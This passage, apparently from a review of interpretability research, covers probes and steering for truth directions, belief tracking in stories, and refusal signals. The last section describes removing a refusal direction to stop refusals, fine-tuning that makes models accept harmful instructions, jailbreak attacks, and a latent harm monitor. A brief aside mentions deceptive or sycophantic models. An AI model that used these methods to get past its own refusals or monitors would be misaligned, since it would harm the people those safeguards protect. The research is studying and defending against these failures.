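| Cities with negations, difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Cities with negations, logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities with negations, contrast-consistent search | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| Probable and improbable text, difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

Logistic regression, the usual way to train a linear probe, classified the statements about as well as the difference of means, but steered the 13B model much less. It fits the boundary that best separates the two groups, and may tilt that boundary to avoid interference from unrelated features. The tilt can improve classification while moving the probe's direction away from the one the model uses. However, the difference of means doesn't always steer better. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*,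 found that it did for deception and for awareness of high stakes, but that logistic regression steered better for sycophancy, meaning agreement with a user's false belief.

The last row of the table makes the whole experiment harder to interpret, because the direction for probable text steered the models quite well even though it predicts truth poorly. This may be because truth and probability are strongly correlated on these translations (r = 0.95), but Marks and Tegmark list the result as unexplained.

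A direction that meant "say TRUE" would also have passed this test, because the right label for a true statement was always "TRUE", as in the honest half of the four-cell design. That reading is somewhat less likely because the direction came from statements about other topics and acted before the model reached the words "This statement is:".

### Why "not" broke the early probes

Negation caused the best-known failure. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) describe testing probes of a kind that Azaria and Mitchell had trained on statements like "Penguins can fly". The original data contained no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added statements like "Penguins cannot fly", accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even when the training data included other negated sentences. Contrast-consistent search was also fragile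 when they rephrased sentences with negations.

They argue that common belief will be harder to rule out than negation, because researchers can only label settled facts. Searching for consistency doesn't solve the problem, because common beliefs are consistent too. For example, most Westerners believe exactly one of "the earth is flat" and "the earth is not flat". Marks and Tegmark concede that their data can't separate truth from common belief.

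A reply to the negation problem came from Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler in 2024, who proposed that truth takes up two directions instead of one. Let T be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let N be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The part of the activation that depends on truth is then

T·g + T·N·p

where g is a general truth direction and p is a direction whose meaning flips with "not". Among affirmative statements, true and false ones differ by 2(g + p), so a probe trained only on those finds g + p. Among negated statements, they differ by 2(g − p). The probe's score therefore changes in proportion to

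(g + p)·(g − p) = |g|² − |p|²

If p is longer than g, this is negative and the probe gets negated statements backwards.

In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) found this pattern in a model with 1.5 billion parameters. A direction derived from affirmative statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on new affirmative statements but 0.079 on negated ones. The general direction reached 0.954 on negated statements.

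For statements about cities, the product T·N is +1 whenever the sentence pairs a city with its own country, whether or not the sentence contains "not". A probe that detects that Paris and France belong together would therefore look like a truth detector on affirmative statements but fail on negated ones.

The newest evidence suggests that models represent something like this association in earlier layers and the truth in later ones. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained a probe at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. In layers 4 to 10 of 32, probes trained on affirmative statements classified almost all affirmative statements correctly and almost all negated ones incorrectly. By the middle layers, they classified both kinds accurately. At layer 7, p accounted for about 38% of the variance related to truth and g for about 10%. The two were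 about equal at layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, and g accounted for more after that. So the pair of directions seems to be a stage in the computation, and some of the early failures probably came from the choice of layer. That doesn't explain all of them, since Herrmann and Levinstein saw poor accuracy at several layers.

### One truth direction or many

Negation is only one way statements vary. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) compared truths by definition, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds and ethical judgments. In Llama 3.3 70B, a probe trained on any one of these worked well on the others. These probes failed on some kinds of lying, including lies told to please a user, but a probe trained on all the data together detected those too.

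To find out what the types of truth share, researchers trained a probe on all the data, removed its direction from the activations, trained another, and repeated this several times. The first direction alone was between 85% and 100% accurate, depending on the domain. After removing the shared directions, they could still find others that worked in one domain but were close to guessing elsewhere. General and domain-specific truth directions therefore coexist. A probe trained on one domain picks up a mixture of both, which explains why earlier studies could reach opposite conclusions.

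Probes generalize less well when the model has to work out the answer. Poulis and colleagues used statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five names. A probe trained on two-city lists had an AUROC of 0.57 on these five-city lists, whereas a probe trained on five-city lists reached 0.82. The activations therefore contained information about the right answer, but along a different direction. Probes trained on one-step sums transferred well to simple facts, but probes trained on two-step sums scored below 0.65 on three-step sums. Poulis and colleagues didn't check whether the models could answer these questions, so some probes may have failed because the models couldn't.

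Placing "Is the following correct?" before a simple factual statement also changed the best truth direction, making it almost perpendicular to the one for the statement alone. A monitoring tool built on bare statements may therefore fail to detect whether a model represents a statement as true when asked to judge it.

### Four conditions for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions that a representation should meet to count as belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree.

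*Accuracy* means that the representation is mostly right on matters where the model should know the answer. Truth directions do well on simple facts and worse where the model knows less, as one would expect of a belief. On 45 well-known facts, Vicidomini's single direction had an AUROC of 0.938. The AUROC fell to 0.792 on a dataset of more obscure facts, only 32% of which the model could produce itself. Even a perfect belief detector's output would differ from the truth labels wherever the model is mistaken.

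*Coherence* means that the beliefs fit together. Strong belief in a statement should go with strong disbelief in its negation, and "the cup is to the right of the dog" should get the same score as "the dog is to the left of the cup". The best directions from the middle layers now work on statements containing "not" and "and". Models, like people, can't be expected to be perfectly coherent. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models' measured beliefs are rarely exactly coherent but usually need only modest adjustments to become so.

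*Uniformity* means that one method of decoding works across subjects. The results of Ying and colleagues support it fairly well, but the results on counting tasks are evidence against it. Herrmann and Levinstein treat this condition as partly practical. If truth had a different direction for every subject, the model might still track it, but nobody could read its beliefs on a subject without already knowing the answers.

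*Use* means that the model draws on the representation to produce its output, as one draws on a belief. This condition matters most because a signal could meet the other three without affecting the model's output. Models represent many claims that they need not use in this way. For example, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) decoded a story character's false belief separately from the facts of the story.

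Several recent studies found signals that researchers can decode but that don't control the model's answers:

- *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) gave models evidence about cause and effect that contradicted common sense. A stable direction matched the answer that the evidence supported, while the model's yes-or-no answer often didn't. Changing that direction didn't flip the answer.
- *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (2026) examined a direction for the authority of a source. When the researchers took it from facts about states and applied it to facts about countries, or the reverse, it detected authority with an AUROC of at least 0.995. It had almost no effect on which source the model relied on.

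The evidence that models use their representations of truth is mixed. Marks and Tegmark's steering had large effects, but only on a task where the model had to judge directly whether a statement was true. Ying and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B on 1,024 factual questions and measured the odds of the right answer against a plausible wrong one. The domain-specific directions raised those odds by about 5% on average, and the general direction lowered them by about 7%. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be a blend of specific ones, and that only the specific ones affect what the model says. The effects are small, and the general direction also contained material from sycophantic lies, which have little to do with factual questions. Still, the evidence of use is weakest for the general direction, even though it is the best one for reading truth across domains.

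Herrmann and Levinstein describe a more demanding test. A user is about to go out in the rain and asks whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. An experimenter pushes the model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false. If the model then recommends the newspaper, it was using that representation as a belief, because the change affected advice that never mentions truth. Changing a direction that only made the model say "TRUE" would not affect the recommendation.

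### Whether belief needs behaviour

Herrmann and Levinstein examine a model's internals partly because they think its behaviour provides too little evidence of what it believes. Economists can find out what people believe by offering them bets, but a language model can't collect winnings and may not be motivated by them.

Friedman and Duede argue for the opposite approach, which is to observe behaviour in many settings, because they think only this can separate belief from acceptance. They point out that a person can *accept* a claim without believing it. A lawyer preparing a defence, for instance, might accept that the client is innocent and reason as if it were true. Acceptance guides action, can extend across subjects and has to be fairly coherent, so it could pass most of the tests for belief. But acceptance depends on what is at stake, while belief responds to evidence and stays the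 same from one setting to the next.

This objection is strong against probes trained on lists of bare facts. It is weaker against internal methods in general, because researchers can also vary the stakes and the evidence while they record activations.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, show how much can be learned from behaviour alone. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. They asked 16 questions about each case. In some, the model had to give a probability, and in others it had to make a decision or respond to a bet. They then inferred a single number, z, for each case from some of the answers and tested whether it could predict the rest.

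For the most capable models, predictions based on a single number per case, z, ranked the answers correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, and allowing two numbers brought no detectable improvement. Weaker models were much less predictable. These results weaken the claim that models' behaviour is too limited to reveal beliefs. But the method would miss a model that kept up the same pretence through all 16 questions, because z would then reflect the pretended belief. Detecting such a model is one of the main reasons to look for a truth direction.

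Smolin and Wilder's equation for decisions also makes clear what a truth direction leaves out. The probability of acting, for example by testing a patient, follows

logit P(act) = α + β[logit(z) − logit(τ)]

where logit(x) = log(x/(1 − x)), α and β are constants fitted to the model's answers, and τ is the threshold that the instructions imply. If the instructions treat a missed case as twice as bad as a false alarm, τ is one third. If they treat the two errors as equally bad, τ is one half. The equation predicted the strongest models' decisions well even when the instructions expressed the threshold in a way that the researchers had held back from the fitting.

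At best, a truth direction supplies z. Suppose a model puts the chance of kidney disease at 40%, α is zero, and β is positive. The model will probably order the test under the first set of instructions and probably won't under the second, although its belief about the patient is the same. Its beliefs are an even weaker guide to what it will do when its aim is unknown. Herrmann and Levinstein observe that having more true beliefs makes an honest model better at informing people and a deceptive one better at deceiving them.

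## The same text under different questions

A model can use the same information to answer many different requests, so what it represents as true doesn't determine what it will say. Someone who reads "The patient care for Adam" might check its grammar or count its letters. Researchers can hold a text fixed and change the request to see which of a model's activations depend on the text and which on the request.

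A transformer language model computes the activations at each token from that token and the ones before it, so when the question comes after the text, the activations at the text's tokens are the same whatever the question is. An instruction that comes before the text could change how the model processes everything after it, but only experiments can show whether it does.

### Reading a sentence and answering a question about it

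Waldis, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructions shape Production of Language, not Processing*, tested this with five yes-or-no tasks of 5,000 items each. They used models with seven or eight billion parameters from the Llama 3.1, OLMo 2 and Qwen 2.5 families. For each item, the prompt put the instruction before the text, put it after the text, or replaced it with four labelled examples. At every layer, the researchers trained linear probes to predict the correct judgment, once from the average activation over the text's tokens and once from the answer's tokens.

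Across the three kinds of prompt, the probes' accuracy varied by at most ±0.7 percentage points at the text's tokens and ±2.2 points at the answer's tokens. The rank correlation between the probes' accuracy and the models' own, on a scale from −1 to 1, was −0.15 for the text's tokens and 0.62 for the answer's tokens. The models' average accuracy ranged only from about 63% to 66%, but all three prompts led to the same answer on just 48% of items.

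Part of the 0.62 may come from the probe detecting the model's own "yes" or "no", which is among the answer's tokens. This would also explain why the probe agreed with the model's answer most often in the earliest layers, where activations mostly reflect the word itself. But in a control where "no" meant that a text was acceptable and "yes" that it wasn't, the models' accuracy fell by as much as 20.9 points, while the probes' accuracy changed only slightly. This suggests that the answer's tokens also carry some information about the judgment beyond the chosen word.

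All three prompts ask the model the same question. The study comes closest to changing the question in a control that asks whether the text contains the letter "a" a certain number of times. With this control, probes for the original judgment lost about 10 points of accuracy at the answer's tokens but only about 2 at the text's tokens. So the models still encoded, for example, whether a sentence was grammatical, but less of that information reached the answer. A more direct test would ask about grammar and then about stereotypes in the same sentences, and probe for both properties each time.

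To get causal evidence, Waldis and colleagues put the instruction before the text and blocked attention to it. The models' accuracy fell by 4.0 points when they blocked it only for the text's tokens, and by 58.0 points when they blocked it for all later tokens. In the second case, the probes lost only 0.8 points at the text's tokens and 3.0 at the answer's tokens.

The 58-point drop overstates the effect. The models' scores fell from about 66% to about 8%, far below what random yes-or-no answers would score. The models must mostly have stopped answering "yes" or "no", because the instruction also specified the answer format. Waldis and colleagues therefore treat the figure as an upper bound. The 4-point drop is more informative, because in that test the answer's tokens could still draw on the instruction. It suggests that, on average, the models use the instruction mainly after they have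 read the text.

### Scale, training and the kind of task

Probes could read more information from larger models than from smaller ones, and the increase was greater at the answer's tokens than at the text's. From the smallest Qwen model (0.5 billion parameters) to the largest (32 billion), this information rose by 46% at the answer's tokens and by 30% at the text's. In OLMo 2, the increases were 30% and 20%.

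Instruction tuning, the additional training that teaches a model to follow requests, had an even more lopsided effect. It barely changed the readings at the text's tokens but substantially raised those at the answer's tokens. Waldis and colleagues connect this to the *superficial alignment hypothesis*, the idea that such training mostly changes how a model expresses what it already encodes. Some of the gain might also arise because untuned models follow instructions less reliably. If they often fail to answer "yes" or "no", the answer's tokens contain less information for the probe to detect.

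The gap between text and answer also depends on the task. The last two columns show how well the probes' readings predicted the models' answers, item by item:

| Task | Example | Text's tokens | Answer's tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | "The patients/patient care for Adam." | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| Stereotypes | "The strong/weak mover carried the couch to the truck." | 0.29 | 0.58 |
| Consistent reasoning | "It was not/really manly, it was really unmanly." | 0.21 | 0.53 |
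| World knowledge | "Ali is 35 years older than Wei. Ali is Wei's parent/child." | 0.29 | 0.70 |
| Conclusions from a story | whether the banana is in the green basket or the red cupboard | 0.15 | 0.22 |

The text's tokens predict the answer on individual items to some extent. They predict it fairly well for grammar, but neither reading predicts much for the story task.

Blocking the instruction from the text's tokens lowered accuracy on grammar by 13.0 points and raised it on the story task by 6.0. The average drop of 4 points obscures these larger, opposite effects. In both tasks, the instruction affected accuracy through the text's tokens, which is hard to reconcile with the claim in the paper's title that instructions shape production and "not processing".

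A token's position is also an imperfect stand-in for a stage of processing. As Waldis and colleagues acknowledge, the upper layers at the text's tokens already do some of the computation for an output, while the lower layers at the answer's tokens are still far from a decision. Averaging over the text could also hide a change at one or two important words. The study gives good evidence that models encode these judgments whether or not an instruction comes first, but it doesn't show how the instruction leads the model to use them in its answer.

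### How a model looks up what a character believes

Research on stories shows more exactly how a model uses a question to retrieve information from a text. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3-70B stories like this one: Bob and Carla work in a restaurant. Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The model is then asked what Bob believes the bottle contains.

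By patching activations between matched stories, the researchers found that the model reaches the answer in roughly four steps:

1. It labels things by order of appearance. Bob is the first character, the bottle is the first object and beer is the first drink. These labels, called *ordering IDs*, are present at the characters' and objects' own tokens in layers 20 to 34 of 80.
2. The labels for Bob and the bottle are copied to the token "beer", next to its own label. This token now links the first character, the first object and the first drink. Patching finds the combination in layers 33 to 38.
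3. The question mentions Bob and the bottle again, and copies of their labels move to the last token of the prompt. Attention heads match them with the labels at "beer" and bring back the label "first drink".
4. Between layers 52 and 56, the model uses "first drink" to find the token "beer" a second time, and now retrieves the word itself.

Prakash and colleagues call each retrieval a *lookback*. The model places one copy of a label next to information it may need later, and another copy where it needs that information. Attention then connects the two copies. This arrangement makes sense because the model reads the story before the question.

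The best evidence for the last two steps is an answer that is wrong in both of the stories used to produce it. In one story, Carla came second and her cup held coffee. In the other, she came first and her cup held tea. The question was about Carla's cup both times. When the researchers moved the last token's activation from the tea story into the coffee story after layer 56, the model answered "tea". When they moved it between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", which was Bob's drink and the first one in the coffee story. At those layers, the activation evidently represented "the first drink" rather than a particular drink.

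If the story adds that Bob can see what Carla does, the model also has to work out what Bob believes about her cup. Prakash and colleagues found another lookback for this. The sentence about what Bob can see gets its own label, and later tokens use a copy of that label to retrieve information about Carla, probably her ordering ID. In layers 24 to 31, patching only the sentence or only the later tokens didn't change the answer, but patching both did, as expected if the two copies have to match.

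The experiments gave the same results in Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-405B. But nobody in these stories believes anything false. Bob is right about his own bottle, and he is either right about Carla's cup or has no belief about it, so a model can answer by tracking who filled each container and who saw it happen.

The researchers ran a smaller set of tests on BigToM, a collection of stories that does include false beliefs. In one story, a barista doesn't notice a colleague swapping oat milk for almond milk. The same kinds of label appeared at similar layers, but in different subspaces (sets of directions) from before. The procedure seems to carry over between the two kinds of story, but a tool that reads the labels in one kind might well fail in the other.

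### One slot for belief and reality

When a character in a text has a false belief, a model has to keep two values for the same thing. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, gave a model short texts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." The model then completed a query, either "Anna thinks the cup is" or "In fact the cup is". They found that the model stores "blue" and "red" in the same form and selects between them when it reaches the query, rather than using one form for beliefs and another for facts.

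They used *distributed alignment search*, which looks for a small subspace that changes the answer when its contents are swapped between two runs. Unlike an ordinary probe, it chooses directions by their effect on the output. They trained one subspace at the colour's token to control answers about Anna's belief, and it controlled answers about reality almost as well. A subspace trained to control answers about reality also controlled answers about her belief. They call this subspace the *value slot*.

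The difference between belief and reality showed up at the last token of the query. The model usually completes the bare query "The cup is" with the real colour, red. Steele and colleagues took a small part of the activation from another text, in which someone believes, for instance, that a box is green, and copied it into the last token of the bare query. The model then answered "blue", the colour the cup was believed to be. Copying a colour would have produced "green", so they had transferred only the request for the believed value. This test and the reverse test with reality worked in every case, and the other text's colour never appeared in the answer.

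They call the part that they copied a *router*. Belief and reality have separate routers, and neither does the other's job well. The table shows how much of its effect each kind of subspace keeps when researchers train it on belief and test it on reality, or the reverse:

| Kind of subspace | OLMo 2 (7B) | Mistral (7B) | Qwen 2.5 (14B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value slot | 87% | 89% | 95% |
| Router (larger of the two directions) | 1% | 0% | 16% |

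Models also depend on the routers in ordinary use. Removing the belief router from OLMo 2 reduced its accuracy on belief questions from 96% to 0%, and removing the reality router reduced its accuracy on reality questions from 100% to 2%. Removing the router for the other type of question, or a random subspace, made almost no difference.

This comes close to a double dissociation between stored content and the request. Changing the slot changes the colour under either question, while changing the router changes which colour the model reports without altering either colour. This is the clearest evidence so far that the model uses the two separately, but it comes from very short texts about colours and, in one check of the slot, materials.

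Other activations at the same token as the slot show whether a colour is believed or real, though the slot itself does not. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a linear probe on those activations classified with perfect accuracy whether the colour came from the sentence about Anna's belief or the one about reality. The router presumably needs something like this information to find the right colour. The swaps show that the model doesn't keep beliefs and facts in separate stores, though a researcher who had only the probe might conclude that it does.

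Models also use the slot when the text leaves the belief unstated. For example, if Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees only Anna paint it, the model has to infer that Carol thinks the cup is blue. In untuned models, a subspace trained on stated beliefs also steered inferred ones, and vice versa, with 74% to 97% of its full effect. Swapping which painter Carol saw changed the inferred belief about 99% of the time, whereas adding a sentence about who saw what hardly affected stated beliefs. Steele and colleagues suggest that a lookback fills the slot when the model has to infer the belief.

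The main results hold in all three model families, but several extensions rest on a single model:

- Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct appears to reuse the slot for nested beliefs, such as what Anna thinks Ben thinks.
- Qwen2.5-14B appears to have an additional router for selecting the nested value.
- The perfect probe comes only from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and so does a check that the router still works when "reckons" or "is convinced" replaces "believes".

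One control also failed. Copying a belief router into a query already about belief should have changed nothing, but in Qwen it disrupted some answers.

In a companion paper, *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, Steele (2026) reports that a subspace trained to select one kind of value (counterfactual, fictional, past or believed) also works for the other three, again in three model families. The router for belief may therefore be a more general router for things the text presents as other than actual.

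### False beliefs, old photographs and copied lists

Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, asked whether the heads that handle false beliefs have anything to do with minds. They compared three tasks, mainly in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct:

- **Belief:** Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and drives away. Bob then moves the truck to Juniper Lane. Where would Alice look for it?
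- **Photograph:** Someone photographs the truck on Elm Avenue before Bob moves it. Where does the photograph show the truck?
- **Code:** In Python, `b = a.copy()` makes a separate copy of list `a`, while `b = a` only gives the same list a second name. After a change to `a`, what does `b` contain?

Each task also has a version without a mismatch, in which Alice watches the truck move, the photographer arrives later, or `b` is another name for `a`. The researchers patched the output of one attention head at a time between prompts that differed in whether there was a mismatch, in the correct answer, or in both.

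Heads that responded to a mismatch were concentrated in layers 29 to 35 of 48, and heads that retrieved the answer in layers 36 to 46. When both things changed, the sum of a head's two separate effects closely predicted its combined effect (r = 0.98). The mismatch heads were largely the same in all three tasks. Across all heads, the effects of a mismatch correlated at 0.87 between belief and code, 0.85 between photographs and code, and 0.76 between belief and photographs.

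Steering gave similar results. In the mismatch heads, a direction taken from the photograph prompts shifted answers about Alice's belief slightly more than the direction taken from the belief prompts. A direction from the code prompts had about three quarters of that effect. Transfer to the other tasks was weaker. On code prompts, the belief direction had 36% of the effect of the code direction. People may differ from models here, since brain imaging has found a region that responds much more to false beliefs than to false photographs.

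Sahin and colleagues then tested whether the mismatch signal directs the later heads to the answer. They added or removed the signal just before a group of retrieval heads. Those heads then attended more to the other location, but the model usually kept its original answer. When Alice's belief was true, adding the signal made the model answer with the outdated location only 31.1% of the time. When her belief was false, removing it made the model answer with the current location only 5.3% of the time. Where these heads attend therefore only partly determines the answer.

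In the stories, the outdated location always appears first, so a head that seems to detect a mismatch might only represent "first location", much like an ordering ID. In the code prompts, the researchers varied where the answer appeared, and the heads still distinguished copies from second names. But the old value came before the new one there too. The best evidence against the simpler explanation comes from questions about unchanged list elements, where a copy and a second name give the same answer. The heads' outputs still differed between the two, but this test compared activations without intervening on them.

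*Mechanist* (2026) describes an AI research system that found distinct "belief heads" in Pythia and OLMo, which form during training along with the ability to reason about beliefs. This finding does not necessarily contradict the result above, because the system picked out these heads by their importance for belief tasks, and heads that detect mismatches in general would be important for those tasks too. Sahin and colleagues also leave open that models have other circuits specific to belief.

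### Whether a request selects from stored content

The probing study and the work on stories both suggest roughly that the model stores information as it reads, that this information stays in place, and that the request determines what goes into the answer. This summary is useful, but it goes beyond the results in several ways.

In the story experiments, the question always came after the story, so it couldn't have changed the activations at the story's tokens. Those experiments show how a model retrieves stored information when asked, but they don't test whether an earlier request would have changed what the model stored. Only Waldis and colleagues tested that, with prompts that put the instruction first, and they found that the instruction affected how models processed grammar.

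When researchers train a new probe for each prompt, the probes' accuracy can also stay the same while the direction they use changes completely. Poulis and colleagues saw such a change when they put "Is the following correct?" before a factual statement. *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations* (Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2024) probed 12 Pythia and Llama 2 models for characters' beliefs and found that changes to the prompt that kept its meaning could lower the probes' accuracy. The probes read activations at the last token, where Waldis and colleagues would also expect variation. Someone building a tool to read beliefs at the end of a prompt therefore can't assume that the content there is stable.

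The word "selecting" also describes some requests better than others. The text about Anna's cup contains both "blue" and "red", so the model only has to pick one. With a function vector for antonyms, the model has to produce "cold" from "hot", and "cold" may not appear in the prompt. In such cases the request determines what the model computes as well as what it retrieves.

Finally, the story experiments test claims in a text, which may differ from what the model represents as true. "In reality the cup is red" is just another sentence in the model's input. Sahin and colleagues note that their mismatch signal may be unrelated to the truth directions found by other researchers. The router is more plausibly an instruction representation, since it makes the model report a certain kind of value and leads to different words in different texts. But the instruction is very narrow, because it specifies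 only whose version of the facts to report.

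## Judging a request harmful and refusing it

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. A model therefore needs some way to recognise that a request is harmful and some state that leads it to refuse. The first resembles a belief, while the second may be closer to an instruction or an output. They are hard to separate because models mostly refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, just as truth and "yes" are hard to separate when a model answers honestly.

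### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found a direction that controls whether chat models refuse. It is the difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless instructions at the tokens just after the instruction. Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful test instructions. Removing the direction at every layer and token position largely stopped these refusals, and adding it made the models refuse harmless instructions.

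The harmful instructions were also the ones that the models refused, so the difference between the averages could reflect harmfulness, refusal or both. Researchers often assumed that this direction represents harmfulness as well as refusal, and used it to estimate how harmful a prompt was.

### Two positions in the prompt

In a chat prompt, a few fixed formatting tokens follow the user's instruction and mark where the reply begins. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 activations at the last token of the instruction with those at the last token of the whole prompt. The model has processed the full instruction by both tokens, so it could represent harmfulness or refusal at either one.

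They separated the two by looking at the models' mistakes. First they averaged the activations for harmful instructions that the model refused, and for harmless instructions that it answered. Then they checked which average the mistakes were closer to:

| Mistake | Last token of the instruction | Last token of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, but the model answered | closer to refused harmful instructions | closer to answered harmless ones |
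| Harmless, but the model refused | closer to answered harmless instructions | closer to refused harmful ones |

The activations group by harmfulness at the end of the instruction and by refusal at the end of the prompt. Zhao and colleagues took a *harmfulness direction* from the first position and a refusal direction from the second. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between them was only about 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. But Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) show in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* that even perpendicular directions can interact when researchers intervene on them, so a low cosine similarity doesn't prove that two directions work independently.

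Some of Zhao and colleagues' labels were also a problem, because they came from runs in an altered prompt format. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, repeated those runs on 18 models and found that the group of harmful requests counted as answered grew three to six times, mostly because it included replies that didn't comply.

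They then tested the same claim in a way that avoids this problem, by comparing models that disagree. Take two models, A and B, and only the prompts that exactly one of them refuses. Let π(A) be the AUROC with which a reading of A's activations predicts A's refusals, and π(B) the same for B. The test statistic is

Π = π(A) + π(B) − 1

If both readings depend only on the prompt and rank the prompts identically, Π is zero. For example, if that ranking predicts A's refusals with an AUROC of 0.7, it must predict B's with an AUROC of 0.3, because B answered everything that A refused. If each reading follows its own model's decision, both AUROCs can be above 0.5, which would make Π positive.

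Across 78 pairs of models, the median Π was 0.04 at the end of the instruction and 0.23 at the end of the prompt. For comparison, Π was 0.45 when calculated from the probability that a model would begin its reply with a typical refusal word. These results support Zhao and colleagues' main finding that the two positions carry different information. However, the test can't detect a tendency to refuse that all the models share, so the reading at the end of the instruction could still partly reflect such a tendency.

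### The reply-inversion test

Steering along the harmfulness direction also makes models refuse harmless requests. This could be because they represent the requests as harmful, but it would also happen if the harmfulness direction were just another refusal direction.

To distinguish these, Zhao and colleagues designed a *reply-inversion* test. The prompt states what a user wants to do and asks whether this could cause harm. The model has to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. Normally, "No" would go with refusing and "Certainly" with helping, but here a harmful request calls for "Certainly". A direction that represents harm should therefore push the model towards "Certainly", and one that merely produces refusals should push it towards "No". Zhao and colleagues illustrate the results with two requests:

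| The user wants to | No steering | Steering along the harmfulness direction | Adding the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| make a cake | "No" | "Certainly" | "No" |
| make a bomb | "Certainly" | "No" (direction reversed) | "No" |

Adding the harmfulness direction makes the model answer that baking a cake could cause harm, which a direction for refusal words could not easily do. The bomb row alone can't distinguish the two interventions, because both lead to "No". But the last column shows the same answer for both requests, as expected from an output direction.

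One reader objected that adding the refusal direction had not produced a refusal, because "No" is a good answer to the question and a model that truly refused would decline to answer it. The researchers replied that the test deliberately restricts the model to two words, and that by "refusal direction" they mean a direction that makes the model produce words with a refusing sense, which vary with the context. They added that without this restriction, the steered model might sometimes decline and sometimes say something like "No". Their reply suggests that the refusal direction is closer to an output representation than to a general decision not to help.

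The objection also weakens the claim that adding the refusal direction leaves the model's judgment of harm unchanged. That claim is based on the model still answering "No" about the cake. But if the direction favours the word "No", the model would give that answer even if its judgment had changed. Neutral answers, such as "A" for harmful and "B" for harmless, would make a better test.

The experiment therefore falls just short of a double dissociation. It gives good evidence that the harmfulness direction is more than a refusal direction, but weaker evidence that refusal can change while the model's judgment of harmfulness stays the same. On ordinary requests, changing that judgment also changes whether the model refuses, as expected if refusal depends on it.

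### What training does to the two signals

Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned models to accept harmful instructions. This changed the models' behaviour but left the harmfulness signal largely intact. They report on their project page that the refusal signal also changed little. If so, the refusal signal can't fully determine whether a model refuses, and fine-tuning must have changed how later processing uses it.

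An exploratory study, *harmfulness directions in olmo*, examined how the harmfulness direction develops during training. Steering the finished model with directions from late in pretraining, before the model had learned to behave as an assistant, had modest effects. Directions from any stage of post-training worked much better. Models may therefore learn to represent harm from ordinary text, and later training may connect this representation more strongly to their behavior.

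Attacks that get models to comply with harmful requests affect the harmfulness and refusal signals in different ways. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined three such attacks on Llama 3.1 8B. At layer 27 of 32, one attack lowered the refusal signal and left the harmfulness signal intact, and another lowered both. The third lowered the harmfulness signal while the refusal signal stayed active, yet the model complied, which is another sign that the refusal signal alone doesn't determine whether a model refuses. With all three attacks, a harmfulness signal reappeared while the model wrote its reply, although it was weaker for the attack that had lowered both signals.

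Chua and colleagues then trained models to activate both signals together. They measured harmfulness as the cosine p(harm) between the harmfulness direction and the activation at the end of the instruction, and refusal as the cosine p(ref) between the refusal direction and the activation at a later formatting token. For each harmful prompt, the training penalty was

L = max(0, m − p(harm)) + max(0, m − p(ref))

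where m is a target level. The penalty disappears only when both cosines reach m. For harmless prompts, the model was penalised for any positive value of either. Chua and colleagues applied the same penalties to the activations over the first 32 tokens of the reply, so that a model that recognised harm only while writing could still stop.

Averaged over four attacks, this reduced the attacks' success rate by a factor of 4.67 in Llama 3.1 8B and 4.75 in Qwen 2.5 7B. The models also refused fewer harmless requests than before. The two directions became more similar in the trained layers and the layers after them.

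The name "coupling" is a little misleading, because the penalty raises each signal separately on harmful prompts and has no term in which one depends on the other. The training also rewards explicit refusals, which may account for some of the improvement. Still, the change in the directions shows that the separation between harmfulness and refusal depends partly on how a model was trained. The separation also varies by layer. In the original Llama model, the two directions were most similar around layer 12 and least similar in the late layers.

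### Monitoring with the harmfulness signal

If a model can represent a request as harmful and answer it anyway, a monitor that reads the harmfulness signal might catch what refusal misses. Zhao and colleagues built one called *Latent Guard*. It compares the activation h at the end of the instruction with the average for harmful examples, μ⁺, and the average for harmless examples, μ⁻:

score = average over layers of [cos(h, μ⁺) − cos(h, μ⁻)]

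Latent Guard classifies a prompt as harmful if its score is zero or more. On one class of attacks against Qwen2, it classified 75% of prompts correctly, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier from Meta.

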